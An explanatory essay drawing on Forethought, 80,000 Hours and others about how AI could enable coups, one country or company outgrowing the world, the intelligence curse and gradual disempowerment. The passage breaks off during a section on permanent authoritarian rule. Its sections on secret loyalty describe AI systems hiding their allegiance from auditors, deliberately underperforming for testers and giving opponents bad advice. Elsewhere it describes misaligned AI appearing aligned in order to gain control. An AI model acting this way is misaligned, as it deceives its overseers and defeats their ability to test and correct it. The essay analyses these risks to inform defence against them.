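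### How coups work without AI

In a military coup, officers use or threaten force to replace the government, usually within days. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one at a time. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020 (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

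Military coups are the better studied of the two. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), examined 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* cites his finding that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one attempt in those years.

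Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others will do. Few officers want to fight their own army, and all want to avoid being on the losing side. Other scholars had treated a coup as a battle, won by the stronger side, or like an election among officers, won by the more popular side.

A made-up example shows how far an officer's choice in a coup can depart from his own opinions. Suppose he would lose ten units of whatever he cares about by ending up on the losing side, and that he can't change the outcome by himself. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he loses 10p on average by staying loyal and 10(1 − p) by joining, so he joins whenever p is above 0.5. Whether he likes the government makes no difference, because he can't affect whether it survives. Now suppose he would lose another two units by breaking his oath. He then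 joins only if p is above 0.6, and if he would lose another ten, he never joins.

A plotter therefore tries to raise p by persuading officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes how it can work even when most of the army hasn't changed sides. This is why plotters so often seize radio stations. It also helps explain why generals succeed more often than captains, since other officers are more likely to believe a general who claims to have the army's support.

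In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) finds Singh's theory useful but thinks it underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and his sample leaves out everything before 1950. In February 1936, for example, Japanese rebols occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to lean towards them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and nobody with influence could support it any longer. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station and announced their victory, much as Singh's theory implies they should. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. In the terms of the made-up example, Orbach's cases suggest that officers can lose a lot by breaking an oath, and that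 civilians can sometimes change p.

If a coup depends on expectations, the force that carries it out can be very small. 80,000 Hours cites three cases from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as both 80,000 Hours and Forethought state. Its plotters had apparently won over or intimidated everyone in Gabon who could have stopped them, but French troops put M'ba back in office after two days. The Ghanaian case is stronger, though its leader, Jerry Rawlings, had already taken power once, in 1979, which probably made his second attempt more credible. These figures count only the soldiers who acted, and each coup also needed a much larger number to stay in their barracks.

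### People who can refuse

A ruler also needs cooperation after a coup, because someone has to do the work of the ministries that soldiers have seized. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that faced so much discontent across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

Officials can also refuse an elected leader who is trying to escape the law. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals had made it a national scandal, and Nixon resigned within a year.

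According to Davidson, US military personnel very strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same way. This deters them from breaking their oaths and keeps p close to zero, so a sensible plotter doesn't attempt a coup. Forethought's three risk factors are ways AI could remove this protection.

### Singular loyalty

First, leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. A head of state might do this in the ministries and the army, a general in the forces under their command, and a chief executive inside a company.

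AI systems and robots would have to work well enough for the institution to manage without its people, and they would have to obey even an order to take part in a coup. Forethought thinks an army is unlikely to train its systems for coups. The systems would more likely learn to follow orders in ordinary operations, and nobody would be sure how they would respond to an order to join a coup. Someone who could find out in advance would take a much smaller risk than plotters do today.

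A democracy might let one person control an army of AI systems, because even leaders with no thought of a coup have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and it is hard to write down what the systems should do instead of simply obeying. The law, a superior's instructions and ordinary morality can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities will disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which to follow when the two conflict.

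Today's military AI also sets a bad precedent, because it follows instructions and leaves its human operators responsible for keeping within the law. If an army replaced those operators with AI but kept this rule, it would remove the legal check without anyone having decided to remove it. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but he told Filan he couldn't be confident its text would forbid a robot army loyal to the president.

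Open loyalty makes the other two risk factors more likely. An AI system that does research and will do whatever the company's chief executive asks can build hidden loyalties into the next generation of systems. And as AI replaces employees, fewer people have access to the company's best models.

### Secret loyalty

If an openly loyal AI system would meet too much resistance, someone might try to hide its loyalty. Forethought has in mind a secretly loyal system that pursues its real principal's interests flexibly, as a human spy would, including in situations the principal never foresaw. This is more than a backdoor, which makes a system misbehave when it receives a particular input.

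Executives at a leading AI project are in the best position to make AI systems secretly loyal to them, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. At present this would take a lot of technical work by people who could reveal the plan. Forethought expects that to change when AI systems do most AI research. An executive could then assign the work to systems that already obeyed them, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. The army might end up with disloyal systems even if nobody had tampered with the military product directly, because the AI that designed it was already compromised.

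The scheme fails if auditors can find the hidden loyalty. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but these are still crude and easy to discover. Detection will improve, and creating a secret loyalty might require unusual training data that an auditor would notice. 80,000 Hours thinks secret loyalties may be easy to defend against but "wouldn't bet on it". An auditor with weaker AI than the company and no access to its training data would struggle to find them.

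A secretly loyal system could also reserve its strongest capabilities for its principal. It could perform worse for everyone else, including the officials who test it, so that they would underestimate what the technology could do. It might give the principal's opponents bad advice.

### Exclusive access

The third risk factor is that a few people, such as executives or senior officials, could have far better AI than everyone else. Their project would need to be well ahead of its rivals, and they would need access to better AI than their own colleagues had.

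The first gap is hard to keep open today. According to Forethought, the cost of developing a frontier model grows about 2.5-fold each year, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold. So developers with less money can often match the frontier models of a year or two ago. This lag would matter much more if AI research became fully automated. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in four months. At that pace, a company four months ahead would have a lead comparable to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

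The second gap could open for good reasons. A company might restrict its best hacking or weapons-design model because it is dangerous, and its chief executive might then claim an exemption. A head of state could demand the same access, citing national security. If the company no longer employed human researchers, it might have no other staff who needed the model.

Forethought estimates that a leading project could soon control the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The estimate accounts for AI being able to work all 8,760 hours in a year, against about 1,800 for an average American worker. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers, so the range runs from a quarter of the world's research workforce to 2,500 times its size. Even the lower number would be a great advantage if one person could set all of those workers to a single task, but the more extravagant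 scenarios are harder to believe at that number.

It is also uncertain how much better AI will be at politics than people are. In August 2025 Davidson said that recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, and recalled one in which AI comments ranked near the top on a Reddit debating forum. He expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell why.

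Someone with exclusive access could use it to obtain the other two advantages. AI advisers might help a president get obedient systems into the army, or help an executive hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. Davidson considers this the most obvious use of exclusive access.

### From an advantage to a seizure of power

Forethought distinguishes coups that use military AI from more conventional ones in which AI helps the plotters. It describes four ways someone could gain control of military AI. The army might give its systems a flawed chain of command that puts one person's orders above the law, or it might buy systems with a secret loyalty. Someone with superior hacking ability might take over otherwise sound systems, especially if most of them share the same weaknesses. Or someone might secretly build a new force, using AI and robots for work that today requires thousands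 of people, any of whom could report it. The last route is the only one that doesn't require the army to have automated first, but it needs the most advanced technology.

Conventional routes to seizing power depend less on AI. AI could raise the background risk of a coup by causing mass unemployment or a crisis between great powers. It could also make a government less dependent on its citizens, if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies. A head of state could use AI more directly, to find legal weaknesses in the constitution or to prosecute many more opponents than human lawyers could handle. Forethought points out that democracy has already eroded in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela without help from AI.

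One of its scenarios fits Singh's theory closely. Most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers gain control of it and use it to tell the others that the coup has broad support and is already over. The plotters have no robot soldiers, but they can create the expectation that earlier plotters tried to create by radio. They can also reach each officer separately, through a source he trusts. Turkey's plotters had no such channel, and people could hear from Erdoğan directly.

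### Who would still have to agree?

In Davidson's simplest story of an executive coup, a president controls military AI but has no special strategic help. During a confrontation with China, the United States rushes AI into its army. The president insists that the systems follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has a record of punishing people who resist, and he gets his way. The table shows whose cooperation he would need at each stage, and whose he would need if his army were still human.

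| Stage | With a human army | With an automated army |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom the army obeys | Soldiers already swear loyalty to the Constitution, and he would have to win them over | Officials who write the requirements, companies that supply the systems, legislators who pay for them |
| Ignoring a court or the legislature | Officials willing to carry out unlawful orders | The few officials whom AI hasn't replaced |
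| Clearing away protesters | Commanders and soldiers willing to act against fellow citizens | Nobody, if the systems obey |
| Keeping other forces from intervening | Most officers, at least passively | Any remaining human units, and the AI systems that he doesn't control, at least passively |
| Governing afterwards | Civil servants, police, workers and taxpayers | People who maintain the AI, until AI can do that too |

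Seizing power this way still requires human cooperation, but mostly at the first stage, when nobody has yet done anything illegal. An official who approves the requirements for a command system is taking part in an ordinary purchase and can tell himself that later safeguards will prevent abuse, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what is at stake. There are also far fewer such officials than soldiers. Once the system is in place, the president may not need much violence. In Davidson's account, he ignores one check after another, the machines send protesters home, and people gradually realise that nobody can stop him.

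A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole force. Davidson suggests that 10% would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Whether AI systems in that 90% would stand aside depends heavily on how their designers want them to behave. Human officers stand aside partly because they are afraid of backing the loser. An AI system has no career or family to protect, so it might be harder to intimidate if its designers had trained it to defend the constitution. But it might also be easier to deceive, because it would know less than a human officer about what was happening outside. A prudent-sounding rule that AI systems should stay out of politics could create the passive majority a plotter needs.

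### Would anything stop it?

Armies test what they buy and would not want weapons that are secretly loyal to a software company. Forethought replies that the tampering might have happened several generations of AI systems earlier, and that if one AI project were far ahead, nobody else might be competent to inspect its work. This reply is much less convincing if several companies are about equally capable, because they could examine one another's systems. But testing offers little protection if robots are openly built to obey the president, because they would pass any test of that obedience, and whether to build them that way is a political decision.

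Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotter. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally good AI. It also acknowledges some evidence that access is spreading. In one dataset of the most expensive models, the number of organisations rises from four in the period up to 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Filan's question is a good objection to scenarios that depend on exclusive access, and Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that such access would be enough without loyal systems in the army. It is a weaker objection to the story in the table. The legislature's AI might warn it early and give it excellent legal advice, but that would be little use if the legislature did nothing before the president controlled the robots.

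A company that tried to seize power would also have to keep the government from stopping it. Arms manufacturers have built fighter planes for a century, and Davidson knew of none that had used them to take over its own country. He reasons that a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and other manufacturers to join the conspiracy. Both obstacles would weaken if the weapons operated themselves and one company's AI designed all of them. Forethought adds that antitrust cases take years and that delaying political action is usually easier than starting it. Still, a government that commands human soldiers can occupy a data centre and arrest its owner without waiting for an antitrust ruling. An executive would have to stay unnoticed or make the state too dependent on the company to act. Forethought considers secretly building an army riskier and less plausible than first acquiring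 a huge industrial base, then converting it to military use when the government intervenes.

The government might respond to the danger by taking over AI development, but the official in charge could then seize power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the United States puts all frontier AI under one national project in 2030. The project's director replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and uses them to build a secret loyalty to him into the army's new systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. All three risk factors contribute, and the director obtains most of his power legally.

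Finally, an AI that can seize a country for someone might keep it, which should deter anyone who knows their systems are unreliable. Davidson answers that the most worrying misaligned AI seems aligned, so a president who was fooled would go ahead anyway. A commenter on Forethought's report argued that the coup would then make an AI takeover easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI with force and can't readily use people to control it. Rulers have taken similar risks with human allies. The Kremlin relied on Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries until June 2023, when they marched towards Moscow. Fear of betrayal probably deters cautious people, but someone willing to attempt a coup has already accepted a fair chance of prison or death.

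## How could power concentrate without a coup?

A few people could also gain most of the world's power without anyone overthrowing a government. Researchers have described three ways. One country or company might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments might stop needing their citizens because AI companies pay most of the taxes. Or people might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that humans in general lose their influence. All three could start without a plot, and most of the people who contribute may only want to make money or protect their country.

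### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson called the piece speculative and said he held its conclusions lightly.

A made-up example shows how fast shares of world output could change. Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share today, and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It starts out producing a third as much as everyone else combined, and that ratio grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262, each year. The country reaches half of world output when the ratio has tripled, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.262, or 4.7 years. To reach 99%, the ratio has to rise 297-fold, from 1/3 to 99, which takes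 24.5 years.

| Share of world output | Years needed if others grow 3% a year | Years needed if others grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 14.2 | 41.2 |
| 99% | 24.5 | 71.1 |

In this example, other countries' output still doubles over the 24.5 years, but the leader's grows about 600-fold. The second column of years shows that the result depends heavily on whether the others can copy what the leader does.

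Davidson's own argument doesn't assume that the leader simply has a higher growth rate. At present, he notes, output doubles about every 30 years, and if two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for every country. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the larger has doubled its output, it is three times the size of the smaller, and by the time it has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe part of the path.)

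Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August 2026 bet on the question. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per head will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At those stakes, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is one in five. They may think the chance is much higher, since money would be worth less to them in a world that had become so rich. Even if they win, one year of 15% growth would be much less than 25 years of 30% growth.

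### What could stop one country from pulling away

When countries trade, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, so a larger economy doesn't automatically grow faster than a smaller one. If the United States, with 25% of world output, stopped trading with other countries, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is 200%, so the multiplication presumably applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

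No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to work out how to build them itself if it stopped trading. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. In an economy that doubles every 30 years, that would be a disaster because recovery would take almost 48 years, but if output doubled every year, recovery would take 19 months. A government that expected such fast growth might accept the loss, threaten to stop trading to get a better deal, or cut its ties gradually.

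Davidson finds another objection much more convincing: technology spreads. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had developed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph of how performance improved as the model did more computation per question, and Davidson says even this announcement made similar systems much easier to build.

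American companies would also have good reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company with superhuman AI could make a lot of money by selling the AI's advice to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The AI would tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there too. To prevent this and increase America's share of future output, Washington would have to ban sales that make the country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

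A commenter on Davidson's article expected much less to leak, because once AI systems do all the research, no human researcher knows the secrets and no human spy can get a job in the laboratory. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. The point about secrecy is a good reply to worries about espionage but a weaker one to the German example, in which the technology spreads because companies sell it.

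Davidson thinks the most likely attempt would come from a coalition of the United States and its allies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, and he sees existing export controls on AI chips as a first step. Another candidate is a small group that has already taken over the United States in a coup and runs its government and economy with obedient AI. For that group, outgrowing the world would be a way to extend its coup rather than an alternative to one. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from a history of how Europe's economy pulled ahead of China's, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. But politicians often make such promises, and few would ban their own companies' most profitable exports.

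Members of a coalition might also worry about being left behind next. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a coalition united by an ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away.

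He deliberately leaves out war. This is a big omission, because countries that saw themselves becoming irrelevant would have a strong reason to act while they still could, and several of them have nuclear weapons.

Two extensions of the argument are even more speculative. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system could have vastly more energy than everyone else. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, unless the first to arrive can take everything. But if a country already had 90% of world output, claiming 90% of space would stop the others from catching up once technology had reached its limits.

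A company might outgrow the world too. Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. If a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated at the time that capital would take about a year to double after AGI, so the same growth would take nine years and rivals would have plenty of time to catch up. He later added that he found the scenario more plausible, because AI might by then be far more capable than he had assumed, but he still called it unlikely.

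If one country outgrew the rest of the world, its citizens might still govern it, so that growth would not by itself put a handful of people in charge. Whether citizens kept control would depend on what their government needed from them.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. Its introduction warns that automating all work would remove "the need for regular people in our economy". Powerful institutions would then have much less reason to look after anyone who isn't powerful.

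80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about democracies. Governments are supposed to serve their citizens, but they also gain from doing so, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, governments would lose this incentive.

Suppose a government collects 80 billion dollars a year from taxes on wages, and a school programme that costs 4 billion would raise those wages by 10%. The programme would bring in 8 billion, so even a selfish government would pay for it. Now suppose AI does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 5 billion. The same programme would bring in half a billion, so it would no longer pay for itself. A government might still fund it because voters want it or ministers care about children.

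In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described how power could concentrate while elections continue. In her scenario, the candidate who offers people the nicest material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes.

Drago and Laine's term refers to the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals can harm the countries that have them. In the political version of this idea, a government that can fund itself from oil doesn't need to tax its people much, so they have less leverage to demand a say. Political scientists have tested this for decades and still disagree.

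In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences. He suggested three reasons. Oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces pressure for democracy. It also pays for police and soldiers. And a country can get rich on oil without the education and skilled work that usually help people to organise.

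Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought such comparisons could mislead, because oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides their oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some results suggested they became less so.

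Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the curse began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits, so the oil did little to reduce governments' dependence on taxpayers. After governments took control of the oil, it began to help dictators stay in power.

If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters a lot who gets the profits from AI. A state that taxed them heavily would look most like an oil state. If a few companies kept the profits, the state might be poor and the companies could hold the power. There is also much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies than that it helps dictators stay in power. Norway was a stable democracy when it started producing oil in 1971 and still is, which should reassure people in similar countries.

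A Norwegian prime minister who wanted to rule by force would still need thousands of Norwegians to help, however much oil money the government had. AI might remove that need, so the danger from AI may be greater than the history of oil states suggests.

Pensioners are another awkward case for Drago and Laine's argument. Rich democracies spend huge amounts on them, largely because they vote, even though they have stopped working and will never pay much tax again. This suggests that votes can protect people even when the economy doesn't need their labour. The test isn't quite fair, though, because pensioners have children who work, and today's workers want a pension of their own one day. Drago and Laine expect laws and institutions to become unstable if nobody in power has a material reason to uphold them, so they also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

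### Gradual disempowerment

A country funded by AI profits would still have some humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that no humans might eventually be in charge, even if no AI system ever schemed against people. They presented a shorter version of their paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

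Their argument assumes that economies, cultures and states now serve people reasonably well, partly because these systems need human participation and partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. In its own profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours accepts that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but points out that people have become richer and live longer over time.

People influence the economy as workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, wages make up less of total income, so people can buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Companies would increasingly sell to other companies and to AI systems that buy for those companies. People might still become richer for a while as total output grew, but they would have less say over what that output was for. Eventually they might have trouble paying for land and energy that more productive users also wanted.

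Culture has always depended on people to create it and pass it on. An idea that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out with them, which puts some limit on how harmful a culture can become. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work would weaken that limit. In an example from 80,000 Hours, media companies use AI to make their content increasingly addictive, and the methods developed for entertainment later become tools of political persuasion.

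A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI revenue to an oil state, much as Drago and Laine do, and add that AI could also take over administration and security. The state might keep working very efficiently, but its officials might no longer understand its systems well enough to change what those systems do.

Each change makes the others more likely. Companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits lobbying for friendlier laws, which let them automate more. As people get used to relying on AI, they may object less to the laws and the automation. Using one system to correct another can also just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies heavily and gives everyone an income, people can keep buying what they want, but they depend on the government, and the government depends on the AI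 companies.

### Why noticing might not be enough

People could see all this happening and still fail to stop it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a corporate board that overrules its AI. The share price plummets because the AI had a far better business strategy. The directors have the legal power to do this and could accept the loss, but investors would then prefer companies whose boards followed the AI's advice.

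The same thing could happen to countries. If an army with humans in charge would lose to a fully automated one, two rivals might both automate their armies even if both would prefer that neither did. An agreement could solve the problem if each could check that the other was keeping to it. But the longer they waited, the fewer humans either army would have to carry it out.

Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry is that people would need to use the same tools that automation has weakened. A strike does nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers. A boycott has little effect if most customers are other companies. Voting would probably last longest, since a constitution can protect it even when voters have no economic value, but it depends on officials carrying out the result.

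Gradual disempowerment was still fairly obscure outside AI safety until October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented it to a general audience, with one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates the role of robots in workplaces, told CBS that it was at the top of his list. A day later, Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, connected it to students who let chatbots think for them and to hikers who got stranded after an AI planned their trip. These examples are easier to picture than an economy without human customers, but they are only a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues meant, because even people who think perfectly clearly could be unable to stop their employers from automating.

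### Interfering with what people know

People can resist any of these changes only if they understand what is happening. 80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for anything that damages people's ability to make sense of events and coordinate in their own interests. It considers this the least studied part of the problem and describes four ways it could happen, some without anyone intending it.

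AI companies and governments might keep their most important work secret, either to hide what they are doing or because they can't share the details safely. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, perhaps only because nobody thought carefully about how training would affect the advice. Powerful groups might also run persuasion campaigns. For example, an AI could prepare a separate campaign for every member of Congress, with arguments, money and help with re-election.

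Each of these could help power concentrate. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would be more likely to succeed if its rivals underestimated its AI until it was too late for an embargo. Citizens who relied on biased advisers might not realise that their elections no longer mattered. Directors who got all their information from their AI might never think of disagreeing with it, unlike the directors who overruled theirs.

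Most of the evidence that AI already has effects like these concerns individual users. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might undermine a user's judgement about beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This is a reason to take the risk of biased advice seriously. But someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave a partner hasn't lost political power, and the study wasn't designed to measure whether a society can still tell who governs it.

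80,000 Hours accepts that people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good and that AI might not get past them. It also doubts that epistemic interference alone could produce extreme power concentration. Such interference would matter most when people needed to act quickly, because anyone trying to prevent action would only have to create enough doubt for long enough.

### Couldn't loyal AI protect people?

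The most obvious objection is that AI could help people defend themselves. If ordinary people had AI systems that were loyal to them, those systems could read every bill before parliament, manage their owners' savings and warn them when a policy would reduce their influence. People could vote to tax AI companies, buy shares in them and use AI to negotiate agreements that are too complicated to reach today. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to doubt that gradual disempowerment is a pressing problem, including that advanced AI might solve it by default.

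David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its users told it to. Each user may want something that makes sense for them but leaves everyone worse off. For example, a manager who replaces the staff with AI is acting in their own interest, and a loyal AI would help.

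Loyal AI could still help if people used it to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously and recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they add that the delegates must remain competitive. The disagreement is mainly about whether they can. If an AI that stops to check what its owner values is nearly as effective as one that doesn't, people can use it without falling behind, but if it is much slower, its users will keep losing to those who don't use it.

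Capital ownership would do little to protect people who own almost none. Suppose capital income rises to 95% of all income and wages fall to 5%. If the poorer half of a country owns 2% of the capital and earns a third of the wages, they would receive about 3.6% of the country's income. They would be half the electorate, so they could in principle vote for a much larger share. They could have excellent AI advisers, but the richer half would probably have better ones.

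The objection seems strongest for a democracy in the early stages of automation. Voters still have economic leverage, courts still depend on human judges and officials, and the government can tax AI companies before it depends on them. The objection is weaker between hostile countries, because no election covers both. So loyal AI might solve much of the problem if people used it early enough, but less of it if they waited until the damage was obvious.

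Another objection is that technological progress might stop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress. If AI became able to do most office work but robots remained clumsy, people would still have valuable labour to withhold. Much harm would still be possible, but a complete and permanent loss of human influence would be less likely.

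Some people might not mind losing control. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which humans live happily in a society managed by benevolent AI systems, and another in which humanity decides to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. It worries that humanity would hand over control without meaning to. The AI systems that inherited the world might have no conscious experiences, or might spend their time in ruthless competition with one another. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

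### One problem or three?

| | Outgrowing the world | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence | Other countries | Citizens of an automated country | People in general |
| Who has power afterwards | One country or company | Officials and owners of AI | Possibly no human |
| Main reason for doubt | Technology spreads | Established democracies may survive | Loyal AI may help people cooperate |

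The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment both happen mainly because institutions stop needing people. A country could outgrow the world, however, while its own citizens stayed fully employed and in control.

The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment differ in whether the people at the top could still change course. The owners of a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could slow down, overrule their systems or give away half their profits, and still own the company afterwards. If ten equally advanced companies competed fiercely, their owners might be just as rich, but any owner who ignored the AI's advice would lose the business to someone who followed it. These owners could not change course, even though their AI systems served them as faithfully as the monopoly's systems served its owners.

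Rule by a few people can also turn into a loss of human control over AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect early adopters of AI to gain power, which encourages everyone else to copy them. A country might therefore be an oligarchy for some years before the oligarchs found that they couldn't overrule their own AI systems.

This makes it harder to choose a remedy. Breaking up an AI monopoly would take power away from its owners, but it would also increase the competition that pushes people to hand over decisions. A single international project could slow down at any time, but its leaders would have the kind of power that Drago and Laine fear. Taxing AI companies while voters still have leverage looks more promising, since it could give people an income without relying on a monopoly or unchecked competition, though it would also make the government more dependent on those companies' success.

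## Could AI make authoritarian rule permanent?

No dictatorship has yet proved permanent, so longtermists who fear permanent tyranny need a reason to think AI would change this.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long tyranny could last. Totalitarian rulers try to remake how their subjects think and behave, while ordinary authoritarian rulers mostly want obedience. Caplan thought authoritarian rule was already durable, and wanted to know why the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted.

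The Nazis fell because they lost a war, and Caplan saw every reason to think Hitler would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and both were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems softened only under successors who were less willing to sacrifice lives. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he couldn't control.

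Caplan thought successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with the outside world, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If it stayed open, its future leaders would learn that life was better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, since its officials would have no better society to compare it with and no rival to keep up with.

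New technology could also help with succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep sceptics out of the party, and life extension might keep a ruler in office. Caplan thought surveillance would help much less, because the dangerous sceptics were inside the party, and because after Stalin the Soviet Union had kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

Caplan's 5% estimate was for a totalitarian world government that emerges within a thousand years and then lasts at least another thousand. He put the probability at 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom had suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly on the technology for long enough. An intelligence explosion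 would weaken this reply, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

### Closing the exits

| How regimes end | Past example | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
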